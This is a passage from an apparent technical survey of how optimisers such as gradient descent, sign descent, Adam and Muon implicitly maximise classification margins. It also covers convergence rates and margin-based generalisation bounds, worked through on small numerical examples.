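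The support vector machine avoids this by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the average hinge loss, which favours the shortest vector with zero loss. Molitor, Needell and Ward (2019) explain in *Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* that, on separable data, the minimiser is exactly ŵ once λ is small enough. In the two-point example, any positive λ up to 0.75 works. The threshold is usually unknown, so they lower λ gradually during training. After k updates, the distance to ŵ is at most of order k^(−1/6), or very slightly more.

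*Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (2020) changes the loss instead of adding a penalty. With its "complete hinge loss", gradient descent shrinks the gap between the classifier's margin and the maximum margin at a rate of order 1/t.

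## How does the choice of optimiser decide which margin is maximised?

Gradient descent approaches the l2 maximum margin, and boosting with small steps approaches the l1 maximum margin. Both are forms of steepest descent, which can be defined for any norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that steepest descent in a given norm maximises the margin measured in that norm.

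### Steepest descent in a norm

Among all moves of the same length in the chosen norm, steepest descent takes the one along which the loss falls fastest. If g is the gradient of the loss, this is the direction u with norm 1 that makes −g·u as large as possible. The largest value, D, is called the dual norm of g, and the step is ηDu, where η is the step size. Three norms give familiar methods:

- **l2.** The best u points along −g, so the step is −ηg. This is gradient descent.
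- **l1.** The absolute values of u's coordinates must add up to 1, and it is best to spend the whole amount on the coordinate where g is largest in size. This is greedy coordinate descent, which boosting performs on the exponential loss.
- **l∞.** This norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so each coordinate of u can be +1 or −1 regardless of the others. Each one takes the sign opposite to its gradient. This is sign descent, which usually omits the factor D, so that only η sets the length of the step.

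The theorem holds for separable data, the exponential loss and any starting point. The step size η must stay bounded and not exceed 1/(R²L), where L is the current loss and R is the largest dual norm of any feature vector. The minimum margin then converges to Γ, the maximum margin in the chosen norm. If only one direction attains Γ, the direction of w converges to it.

The proof follows Telgarsky's argument for shrinkage. With labels absorbed into the features, −g = Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ)xᵢ. Let v be a vector of norm 1 with margin Γ. Then

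D ≥ −g·v = Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ) v·xᵢ ≥ ΓL.

So ln L initially falls by at least Γ per unit of distance, and its curvature along the step is at most R². For steps of length s from w = 0, the same reasoning as for boosting with small coefficients then gives

minimum margin ≥ Γ − (ln m + ½R² Σ s²)/Σ s,

once the right-hand side is positive. A bounded η makes the step length s = ηD shrink along with the loss, so the shortfall tends to zero as the total distance grows.

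In the example from the start, with a point labelled +1 at (2, 1) and its mirror image labelled −1, the l1 separator is (1, 0), the l2 separator is (2, 1) and the l∞ separator is (1, 1). The l∞ separator has equal weights because raising the second weight to the level of the first does not increase the l∞ norm.

| Weight vector | l1 margin | l2 margin | l∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), from coordinate descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
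| (2, 1), from gradient descent | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1), from sign descent | 1.5 | 2.12 | 3 |

The gradient always points along −(2, 1) here, so if each method starts from w = 0, w stays exactly in the direction of that method's separator. From other starting points, w approaches that direction as it grows.

AdaBoost chooses the same coordinates as greedy coordinate descent but can miss the maximum l1 margin, as the eight-by-eight matrix showed. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires the step size η to be bounded. If the best edge is r, then D = rL and AdaBoost's coefficient is at least r, so its η is at least 1/L, which grows without limit as the loss L falls. Gunasekar and colleagues include this bound because exact line search can violate it.

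### Mirror descent and AdaGrad

Mirror descent changes the geometry through a convex function ψ. Each step subtracts ηg from ∇ψ(w) instead of from w. Setting ψ(w) = ½‖w‖₂² gives gradient descent.

For a loss with a finite minimum, such as squared error, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point in the distance defined by ψ. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) note in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that on separable data, mirror descent has a maximum-margin bias that depends on ψ. If ψ = (|w₁|³ + |w₂|³)/3 in the two-feature example and w starts at 0, the gradient of ψ, (w₁², w₂²), stays proportional to (2, 1). So w points along (√2, 1), which maximises the l3 margin.

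AdaGrad has no fixed geometry, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's past squared values. Gunasekar and colleagues show that these sums stay finite on separable data, so the earliest gradients permanently affect the scaling. The limiting direction can therefore depend on the starting point and the step size.

### Full-batch Adam and the l∞ margin

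Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, replaces AdaGrad's sums with moving averages, in which old gradients fade. For each coordinate it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε).

Here m is an average gradient, not the number of examples. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The defaults in the software library PyTorch are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

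If the gradient changes little over the averaging period and is much larger than ε, then m is close to g and √v is close to |g|. Their ratio is close to the sign of g, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with ε = 0 reaches the l∞ maximum margin. Their theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, that β₁ ≤ β₂, and that the first gradient is nonzero in every coordinate. The step sizes must shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and must meet a mild technical condition, which holds for schedules such as t^(−p) with p between 0 and 1.

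For p below 2/3, the upper bound on Adam's margin gap shrinks like t^(−p/2), much faster than the 1/ln t of gradient descent with a fixed step size. Dividing by √v keeps the size of Adam's steps close to η even as the gradient vanishes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 random examples with 50 features. They chose the data set, out of ten, on which the l2 and l∞ separators differed most. After a million steps, Adam had approached the l∞ maximum margin and gradient descent had approached the l2 maximum margin. Setting Adam's ε to 10⁻⁸ instead of 0 made almost no difference.

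### When the stabilising constant takes over

In the limit, however, any positive ε matters, because √v eventually falls far below ε as the gradient tends to zero. The update is then close to −ηm/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum. Bohan Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that Adam with a fixed positive ε converges to the l2 separator.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* reconciles the two results by working out how long each phase lasts. The two-feature example shows why the second phase is so slow. With the exponential loss, and ignoring the averaging, Adam first moves w along (1, 1). The gradient becomes comparable to ε = 10⁻⁸ when z is about ln(1/ε) = 18.4, near w = (6.1, 6.1). The updates then turn towards (2, 1), but they shrink in proportion to exp(−z). To raise w₁/w₂ from 1 to 1.5, halfway to its l2 value of 2, w has to reach about (18.6, 12.4).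 The step sizes add up to about 6 at the switch and about 7 trillion by the time w reaches that point.

The paper proves the general pattern for steps proportional to t^(−p), with p between 1/3 and 1:

| Schedule | Steps until updates follow the gradient | Steps until the l2 margin clearly improves |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | Order (ln(1/ε))^(1/(1−p)) | A power of 1/ε |
| p = 1 | A power of 1/ε | Exponential in a power of 1/ε |

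"Clearly improves" means that the classifier reaches a fixed l2 margin above that of every l∞ separator. At the switch, the classifier still has nearly the maximum l∞ margin. In simulations with ε = 10⁻¹¹, soon after the switch, the updates differed from scaled gradients by only about 6%, but more than 83% of the gap between the two l2 margins remained.

The l∞ theorem therefore better describes a linear classifier trained by full-batch Adam with a small ε in runs of ordinary length. Training long enough to reach the second phase can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on which separator suits the data better.

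### Training on small batches

Most training uses a small batch of examples at each step. Plain gradient descent keeps its l2 bias at any batch size, as Nacson, Srebro and Soudry showed in 2019. With small steps, its updates on separate batches add up to roughly one update on the full gradient. Sign descent lacks this property, because the sum of the signs of the batch gradients can differ from the sign of the full gradient.

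In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) give a simple case in which sign descent fails when each step uses only one training example. The two examples, with labels absorbed, are (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), and w starts at 0. Full-batch sign descent moves along (1, 1) and classifies both correctly after one step. With one example per step, the first example always adds a multiple of (1, −1) to w and the second a multiple of (−1, 1). So w stays on the line through these two points, and no vector on that line classifies both examples correctly, whatever the step sizes and the order of the examples.

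Momentum can repair sign descent by averaging the gradients from many batches before taking the sign. For a broad family of norms, Li and colleagues prove that steepest descent with momentum reaches a margin of at least

Γ − 2(1 − β₁)n(n² − 1)R,

where n is the number of batches in one pass through the data and R now bounds the l1 norm of every feature vector. This guarantee is very cautious. With 10 batches and β₁ = 0.99, it subtracts 19.8R from a maximum margin that cannot exceed 2R. Yet in a simulation with exactly these values, l2 steepest descent still converged to the maximum-margin solution.

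Another fix is variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient by comparing it with the full gradient at the start of the pass. Li and colleagues prove that it restores the full-batch margin for every batch size, though with a slower guaranteed rate.

Without either repair, training on one example at a time can optimise a criterion other than the margin. Li and colleagues study data in which each class has its own feature and the examples differ only in scale. Sign descent on one example at a time then approaches a direction that depends on the number of examples in each class but not on their scales. With full-batch descent, the direction depends on the support vectors instead.

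Adam already uses momentum, but its denominator causes a further problem because it depends on how the examples are batched. Suppose two examples have gradients (1, 1) and (−0.9, 0.9). Their sum is (0.1, 1.9), and full-batch Adam moves both coordinates by about the same amount. When Adam processes the examples one at a time, it computes the denominator from an average of the squares of the separate gradients, which are 1 and 0.81 in both coordinates. The denominators are then roughly equal, so the coordinates move in a ratio of about 0.1 to 1.9, as in gradient descent.

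Baek, Song and Yun (2025) prove this in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* for data in which all the features of any one example have the same absolute value. On such data, Adam with ε = 0 and one example per step converges to the l2 separator if the loss tends to zero and the step size shrinks like t^(−p), with 2/3 < p ≤ 1.

On other data the limit varies. For β₂ close to 1, Baek and colleagues approximate Adam with a simpler algorithm. If its weights and updates converge in direction, and the support vectors are linearly independent, it maximises the margin in a weighted l2 norm. The weight on the square of coordinate k is

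√(Σᵢ cᵢ²xᵢₖ²),

where the cᵢ are the support vectors' coefficients in the solution itself, scaled to add up to 1. The norm and the separator therefore have to be found together. On random Gaussian data, this calculation correctly predicted where single-example Adam would end up, which was neither the l2 nor the l∞ separator. On four examples that each had one large feature, it ended at the l∞ separator.

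Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient and has no separate denominator, is more predictable. Baek and colleagues prove that, at any batch size, a momentum parameter close enough to 1 brings Signum's l∞ margin as close as desired to the maximum.

### Muon and the spectral norm

A multiclass linear classifier has a weight matrix W with one row per class. An example's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, divided by a norm of W. The Frobenius norm is the l2 norm of all the entries of W, so gradient descent maximises the Frobenius margin. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

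Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis proved in 2025 that the ideal form of Muon, a recent optimiser used to train large language models, maximises the spectral margin on separable multiclass data. Any gradient matrix G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the positive singular values. Muon replaces every singular value with 1 and moves W along −UVᵀ. Among matrices with spectral norm at most 1, UVᵀ has the largest inner product with G, so this is steepest descent in the spectral norm. It equalises the singular values, as sign descent equalises the magnitudes of the gradient's coordinates. Muon also applies momentum before this step.

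Computing U and V exactly is expensive for large matrices. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a constant ε, 10⁻⁷ by default. It then applies the polynomial

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

five times to each singular value s, which brings most of them near 1. This procedure, called Newton–Schulz iteration, needs only matrix multiplication.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for two-class problems with matrix features, practical Muon converges to the separator with the largest margin in the Frobenius norm. Muon divides the gradient G by its norm plus a small constant ε, then applies a polynomial five times. Once G is much smaller than ε, the scaled singular values are tiny and only the polynomial's first term matters. The five rounds then multiply each singular value by roughly 3.4445⁵, or about 485, so the update is nearly proportional to G, as in gradient descent.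 The approximation errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent run.

A single training example with the feature matrix diag(2, 1) reproduces the two-feature example. The Frobenius separator is diag(2, 1) and the spectral separator is diag(1, 1). The proof requires very small steps, at most about 0.0005 for this example with the exponential loss. Wu and colleagues' simulations used steps of 0.05 and still approached the Frobenius separator, so the result seems to hold for much larger steps than the proof allows.

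Setting ε to 0 does not restore the spectral margin. In the same example, five rounds of the polynomial then give a first weight between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, so the smaller feature gets the larger weight and the result is neither of the two separators.

The optimiser still maximises the spectral margin if the approximation keeps improving during training. Wu and colleagues prove this for a gentler polynomial, (3s − s³)/2, with a fixed ε and steps proportional to 1/t. The number of rounds has to grow like ln t, and their formula gives 69 rounds at the millionth step. For the standard polynomial, their proof needs an ε that changes randomly with the size of the gradient, and whether a fixed ε can work remains open.

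### Homogeneous networks and the learning-rate schedule

For neural networks, the guarantees are weaker. A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k, as in a network with k layers, no constant terms and the activation max(0, x). Maximising the margin over the parameters of such a network is generally not a convex problem, and the theorems guarantee only a stationary point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but need not be one. Lyu and Li (2020) proved this guarantee for gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends it to ideal Muon and to Adam with ε = 0, assuming that the parameters converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin and that the step size shrinks faster than t^(1/k − 1).

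That last condition excludes many common schedules. For a three-layer network, the steps would have to shrink faster than t^(−2/3). *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam can behave differently when the steps shrink more slowly. Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, can fall by at most a factor of β₂ per step, but in a deep network with large steps the gradient can shrink faster than √v. Early gradients then dominate v and fix the relative scales of the coordinates for the rest of training.

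When the steps shrink more slowly than t^(1/k − 1/2), which includes constant steps for any k above 2, Adam tends towards stationary points of a weighted l2 margin whose weights depend on the run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no fixed norm can describe these limits. With schedules between the two thresholds, they recover the l∞ bias if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero coordinates. A linear classifier has k = 1, so every schedule that decays like a power of t falls on the l∞ side of the t^(1/k − 1/2) threshold.

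Three-layer networks trained on 1,024 images of handwritten digits reached the largest l∞ margins with step sizes of t^(−0.7). Constant step sizes and step sizes of t^(−0.1) gave small margins that fell during training. In a repeat with ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, the l∞ margins stayed in the same order until training ended.

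## How quickly can a linear classifier be driven to the maximum margin?

With a fixed step size, gradient descent's gap to the maximum margin shrinks only as 1/ln t. Other methods are far faster, but papers on fast convergence for linear classifiers use three different targets: a separator (a weight vector with every zᵢ positive), an average loss below some ε, or a minimum margin within δ of the maximum.

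Each misclassified example adds at least ln 2 to the total logistic loss, so an average loss below (ln 2)/m over m examples guarantees that the classifier separates the data. Scaling up any separator brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero but leaves the margin unchanged.

Margins here are l2 margins unless another norm is named. As before, each feature vector is already multiplied by its label. Every feature vector has length at most 1, each method starts from w = 0, and u is the unit vector with the maximum margin γ₂.

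### The perceptron

The oldest method for finding a separator is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It looks for an example with zᵢ ≤ 0, adds xᵢ to w, and repeats until no such example remains. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that this takes at most 1/γ₂² additions:

1. Each addition raises w·u by xᵢ·u, which is at least γ₂. After k additions, w·u is therefore at least kγ₂.
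2. Each addition raises ‖w‖₂² by 2w·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖₂². The first term is not positive, because w did not classify the example correctly, and the second is at most 1. So ‖w‖₂² is at most k.
3. Since w·u ≤ ‖w‖₂, it follows that kγ₂ ≤ √k, and so k ≤ 1/γ₂².

The perceptron stops at the first separator it finds, whatever its margin. On the points (1, 2) and (1, −1), it adds each point once and stops at (2, 1), with a margin of 0.45 when the maximum is 1. (These points are longer than 1, which only changes the constant in the bound.)

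No method that uses one example at a time can improve on Novikoff's bound in general. If the data are m perpendicular unit vectors, the maximum margin is 1/√m, so the bound allows m additions. A combination of only some of the examples has z = 0 on the others, so a separator needs all m. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, prove a lower bound of min{1/(2γ₂²), m} for such methods from any starting point.

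Gradient descent uses every example in every step and separates the perpendicular vectors in one step. For methods that combine full gradients, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of min{ln m/(8 ln 2), 1/(30γ₂²)} steps. The bound is of order 1/γ₂² only if the number of examples is exponential in 1/γ₂². For γ₂ = 0.1, that means about 100 million examples, and the bound is then just over three steps. On data sets of ordinary size, the bound does not rule out methods much faster than the perceptron.

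### Dividing the step by the loss

Gradient descent is slow to reach the maximum margin because its steps shrink as the loss falls, so w grows only like ln t. Dividing each step by the current loss keeps the steps from shrinking. In the two-point example, gradient flow then follows the same path as before, but w₁ grows at a constant rate of 1. The angle to the maximum-margin direction reaches 0.001 radians at t = 231 instead of about t = 10¹⁰⁰.

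For the exponential loss, the update becomes w ← w + g, where g = Σᵢ qᵢxᵢ and the qᵢ are the example weights exp(−zᵢ), scaled to sum to 1. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* that after t steps the margin is within (ln m + 1)/(γ₂t) of the maximum. Nacson and colleagues had earlier proved a gap of order (ln t)/√t, using steps smaller by a factor of √t.

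The proof tracks both w and the weights q. Every g satisfies ‖g‖₂ ≥ g·u ≥ γ₂, and some weighting attains ‖g‖₂ = γ₂ by the l2 version of the minimax identity. Each update multiplies qᵢ by exp(−xᵢ·g), then rescales the weights. Since xᵢ·g is the derivative of ½‖g‖₂² with respect to qᵢ, this is a mirror descent step towards the weighting that minimises ‖g‖₂.

Let S = −ln Σᵢ exp(−zᵢ), which is at most the smallest zᵢ, and let S′, g′ and q′ be the values of S, g and q after one step.

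1. Taking logarithms in the formula for the weights gives S′ − S = g·g′ + (relative entropy of q′ from q).
2. The relative entropy is at least half the squared l1 distance between q′ and q, by Pinsker's inequality. That distance is at least ‖g′ − g‖₂, because no feature vector is longer than 1. Therefore S′ − S ≥ g·g′ + ½‖g′ − g‖₂² = ½‖g‖₂² + ½‖g′‖₂².
3. S starts at −ln m. Adding up t steps gives S ≥ Σ‖g‖₂² − ln m − ½, where the sum covers the t vectors g that make up w. Since each ‖g‖₂ is at least γ₂, the sum is at least γ₂ Σ‖g‖₂, which is at least γ₂‖w‖₂.
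4. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that the minimum margin is at least γ₂ − (ln m + ½)/‖w‖₂. Each step raises w·u by at least γ₂, so ‖w‖₂ is at least γ₂t.

The gain comes from the second step. The cruder bound used for shrinkage guarantees an increase of only ½‖g‖₂² per step, which would prove a margin of half the maximum. AdaBoost's steps also grow relative to the gradient as the loss falls, but this argument doesn't apply to the l1 norm because the largest edge is not a smooth function of the example weights.

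The third step also gives S ≥ γ₂²t − ln m − ½, so the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−γ₂²t), up to a constant factor.

Ji and Telgarsky show that the error in direction is also of order (ln m)/t for almost all data sets, and that this rate is the best possible for the algorithm. Their hard case has one example at (0.1, 0) and m − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The copies push w upwards until it is at least ln m − ln 2 away from the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0), and this offset remains. For the logistic loss they prove the same order of margin gap, but the bound applies only after (256 ln m)²/γ₂² steps, which is about 310 million for 1,000 examples and γ₂ = 0.1.

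### Acceleration in the dual

Because the weights q are solving a minimisation problem, a faster method for that problem might also speed up the margin. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, apply Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to ½‖g‖₂² and translate the result back into updates of w:

v ← (t/(t + 1))(v + g),

w ← w + v + g.

The vector v starts at zero and accumulates past gradients. Its length grows in proportion to t, so the length of w grows in proportion to t². The margin gap after t steps is at most

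4(1 + ln m)(1 + 2 ln(t + 1)) / (γ₂(t + 1)²).

With 1,000 examples and γ₂ = 0.1, this guarantees a margin of 0.09 after about 670 steps. The bound for normalised steps without acceleration requires about 7,900 steps.

The accelerated method also estimates the maximum margin γ₂. At every step t, γ₂² lies between 4‖v‖₂²/t² − 8 ln m/(t + 1)² and 4‖v‖₂²/t². These bounds also hold for non-separable data, where γ₂ = 0, so a user can rule out any separator with a margin above a chosen value.

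Ji and colleagues compared margins on images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. Their method did best, and the batch perceptron, a simple method that directly maximises the minimum margin, beat all the earlier methods based on a loss. On the digits 3 and 5, which were not separable, the batch perceptron did worse on new images than the methods based on the exponential loss.

*On Accelerated Perceptrons and Beyond* (2022) puts this method and older accelerated perceptrons in one framework. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) treats training as a game between two online learning algorithms. It derives the margin rate from their regret, which is how much worse each algorithm does than its best fixed choice.

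*Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) stretches w during training, which for some data can make the margin gap shrink exponentially. The two-point example shows why this can work. Suppose w has reached (10, 0.231) and is doubled to (20, 0.462). Its direction is unchanged, but w₂ is now above the value at which the two points' pulls cancel. Two normalised steps of size ½ bring w₂ back to about 0.231, while w₁ rises only to about 21. This roughly halves the angle between w and the maximum-margin direction, and the angle halves again each time this is repeated.

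### How fast any method can be

Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games*, count how many times an algorithm multiplies the data matrix, whose rows are the examples, by a vector. The perceptron multiplies the matrix by w to find all the zᵢ and then reads one row. Any deterministic algorithm limited to these two operations needs on the order of 1/γ₂² of them to find a separator.

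Gradient methods also multiply the matrix from the other side, because g is a weighted sum of all its rows. This makes acceleration possible. A smooth function with curvature of order (ln m)/δ can approximate the smallest zᵢ to within δ. Accelerated methods can maximise a function with curvature β to within δ in about √(β/δ) steps, so here they need on the order of √(ln m)/δ steps.

For algorithms that multiply the matrix from both sides, Kornowski and Shamir prove that reaching a margin within δ of the maximum can require on the order of δ^(−2/3) multiplications, up to logarithmic factors. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) gives an algorithm that matches this bound. The best rate had been 1/δ for two decades before the same group improved it in 2025. The 2026 algorithm solves a series of easier, regularised games. A multiplication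 that makes no progress on the current game gives new information about the matrix, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

The result also holds for the l1 margin if the matrix of weak classifiers is small enough to multiply. It concerns the number of multiplications and does not yet imply a shorter running time.

When δ is below about γ₂³, Ji and colleagues guarantee even fewer steps, roughly 1/√(γ₂δ). This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because γ₂ can shrink as δ does in the hard data sets used for that bound.

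### Large steps and an oscillating loss

Standard theory for the average logistic loss requires a step size η below 8, so that the loss falls at every step. Neural networks often train with larger steps, and their loss oscillates but falls in the long run. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, show that such steps can also speed up logistic regression.

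The points (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.497) have γ₂ = 0.1. With η = 100, the first step moves w to (5, 12.4), which misclassifies the second point. The next step overshoots and misclassifies the first. The loss rises from 0.69 to 2.8, 5.6 and 8.5 in three steps and is still 6.5 after twelve. But w₁ grows by about 5 per step, which makes it easier to classify both points correctly. After 14 steps, w is (66.4, −0.3) and the loss has dropped to 0.0014. With η = 8, reaching that loss would take nearly 9,000 steps.

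Wu and colleagues prove that once the loss is at most 1/η, it never rises again and falls at a rate of about 1/(γ₂²ηt). They also prove that the oscillating phase lasts at most on the order of (η + m)/γ₂² steps. A larger η therefore makes the loss fall faster in the steady phase but may delay the start of that phase. With T steps and η = γ₂²T/120, the final loss is of order (ln T)²/(γ₂⁴T²), provided that T is at least 120m/γ₂². On the two points above, by contrast, the loss is of order 1/t or more for any fixed step size at which it never rises.

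### When accuracy costs almost no extra steps

Combining large steps with division by the loss makes the bound on the number of steps independent of the target loss ε. Zhang and colleagues use a step size of η/loss, where η can be arbitrarily large. After 1/γ₂² steps, the average of the weight vectors so far has a loss of at most exp(−γ₂²η/4), so a larger η guarantees a smaller loss in the same number of steps. If η is small enough that the loss never rises, however, some data sets require on the order of ln(1/ε) steps.

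When gradient descent uses a huge fixed step size η, the logistic loss gives a weight near 1 to each misclassified example and near 0 to each correctly classified one, so the method behaves like a perceptron that updates on all its mistakes at once. Musat and Boumal (2026) use this in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* to prove that, on a fixed data set, order m/γ₂² steps suffice for any target loss, provided the step size exceeds a threshold that depends on the target and the data.

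Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, show that with two features, a threshold that depends only on m and γ₂ is enough to end the oscillation within order m/γ₂ + ln(1/γ₂)/γ₂² steps. To keep oscillating, w must repeatedly jump across the region of low loss, which widens as w moves along u. Each jump therefore raises w·u by at least a fraction γ₂². The first step makes w·u proportional to η, and other bounds keep it from growing far beyond that, so there can't be many jumps. A lower bound on the number of steps matches theirs up to logarithmic factors.

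They conjectured that the oscillation time is also independent of η in higher dimensions. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) disproved this in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. For a fixed number of examples and a small enough margin, the worst-case time grows like (ln η)ᵏ, where k is two less than the smaller of the number of examples and the number of features. In their hard cases, an example with almost no influence on the current step can repeatedly become important again later. The result is consistent with that of Musat and Boumal, who fix the data first, because the worst data set may change with η.

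Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size of 1/ε reaches loss ε within C lnᵖ(1/ε) steps, where p depends only on γ₂ and the dimension of the space the examples span. The improvement is so far mostly asymptotic. For γ₂ = 0.1 and examples that span three dimensions, their formula gives p = 15, and for ε = 10⁻⁶ the logarithmic factor alone exceeds 10¹⁷. Wen and colleagues obtain an exponent of at most 1 in this case but leave the constant unspecified.

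Gradient descent can converge fast without oscillating if its steps can grow. In *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) fix the step schedule in advance from a known lower bound γ on the margin. Let A be γ² times the sum of the steps so far. The next step is eventually A/(2(ln A)²), which raises ln A by about γ²/(2(ln A)²). So ln A grows like the cube root of t, and the loss falls like exp(−ct^(1/3)) for some constant c, without ever rising. Despite the title, this is slower than the exp(−γ₂²t) of normalised steps, but the schedule can be followed without measuring the loss. They also prove that training on one random example at a time, with steps that do depend on that example's loss, reaches loss ε in an expected number of steps of at most (2m/γ²)(ln(4m/ε))².

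### Which guarantees cover the margin

The large-step theorems mostly bound the loss, but Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that under the logistic loss the direction of w still converges to the maximum-margin direction for any fixed η. Other work describes their proof as requiring non-degenerate data. Under the exponential loss, large fixed steps can make gradient descent diverge because the slope of the loss has no upper limit.

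If η grows with the number of steps T, even the limit of the margin is unknown. The low loss in Wu and colleagues' theorem implies that every zᵢ is of order ln T, but their bound on ‖w‖₂ is of order T, so the guaranteed margin is only about (ln T)/T. The actual margin can be much larger. In the example with η = 100, it is 0.096 after 14 steps, close to the maximum of 0.1.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies a positive margin, because it bounds the loss and w moves at most η per step. For very large η, these two bounds together guarantee a margin of about γ₂²/2 in the long run. For γ₂ = 0.1 that is 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum.

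The table shows how many steps are sufficient to reach each target. Some of the entries come from a compilation by Zhang and colleagues. All rows assume separable data and use the l2 norm. The entries omit constants, and those marked ~ also omit logarithmic factors. The rows for large fixed steps and for preset growing steps apply to the logistic loss.

| Method | Separator | Average loss ε | Margin within δ of γ₂ |
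|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1/γ₂² | 1/γ₂², then scale w up | No guarantee |
| Small fixed step | ~m/γ₂² | ~1/(γ₂²ε) | Exponential in 1/δ, for almost all data |
| Fixed step of order 1/√ε | ~m/γ₂² | ~1/(γ₂²√ε), for ε below order 1/m | No guarantee |
| Fixed step 1/ε | As for loss (ln 2)/m | lnᵖ(1/ε), for fixed data and small ε | No guarantee |
| Preset growing steps | As for loss (ln 2)/m | ~ln³(1/ε), for fixed γ₂ | No guarantee |
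| Step 1/loss | (ln m)/γ₂² | ln(1/ε)/γ₂² | (ln m)/(γ₂δ) |
| Large multiple of 1/loss | 1/γ₂² | 1/γ₂² | No guarantee near γ₂ |
| Dual acceleration | √(ln m)/γ₂ | ~√(ln(1/ε))/γ₂ | ~1/√(γ₂δ) |
| Algorithm of Karmarkar and colleagues | ~γ₂^(−2/3) | ~γ₂^(−2/3), then scale w up | ~δ^(−2/3) |

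## What do large margins guarantee about errors on new data?

Margin bounds assume that training and new examples are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The error of a vote is the probability that its margin on a new example is zero or negative. Margin bounds on this error don't contain T, the number of classifiers in the vote, unlike bounds based on the VC dimension of such votes.

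### Why the size of the vote drops out

To prove the hard-core lemma, Nisan replaced a large vote with a small random sample of its members, and we can do the same here. Suppose we draw N classifiers with probabilities equal to their normalised coefficients and give each draw one vote. For an example with margin θ, Hoeffding's inequality again shows that the margin of the sampled vote is θ/2 or less with probability at most exp(−Nθ²/8). This bound equals 1/m when N = 8 ln m/θ².

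For m = 100,000 training examples and θ = 0.1, N is about 9,200. Even if the original vote has a million members, 9,200 random draws reproduce its margins well enough.

Schapire and colleagues used this idea in 1998 to prove the first margin bound for voting classifiers. Suppose the weak classifiers come from a collection of K classifiers, and let p be the share of training examples with margin at most θ. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) outlines the proof, which goes roughly as follows.

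1. If the original vote misclassifies a new example, its margin there is at most 0, and the sampled margin exceeds θ/2 with probability at most 1/m. The original error is therefore at most 1/m plus the average probability that a sampled vote has a margin of θ/2 or less on a new example.
2. For one fixed sampled vote, this probability exceeds the matching share of training examples by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²). There are at most K^N sampled votes, so the gap is small for all of them at once when t is of order √(N ln K/m).
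3. A training example with an original margin above θ has a sampled margin of θ/2 or less with probability at most 1/m. The matching share is therefore at most p + 1/m on average.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every vote then satisfies

error ≤ p + order √((ln K ln m/θ² + ln(1/δ))/m).

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound covers all votes at once, so it applies to whichever vote boosting produces from the data. More rounds don't weaken the bound, and they strengthen it if they raise the margins.

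### From the minimum margin to all the margins

If every training example has a margin above θ, then p = 0, and Breiman showed in 1999 that the square root can go:

error ≤ order (ln K ln m/θ² + ln(1/δ))/m.

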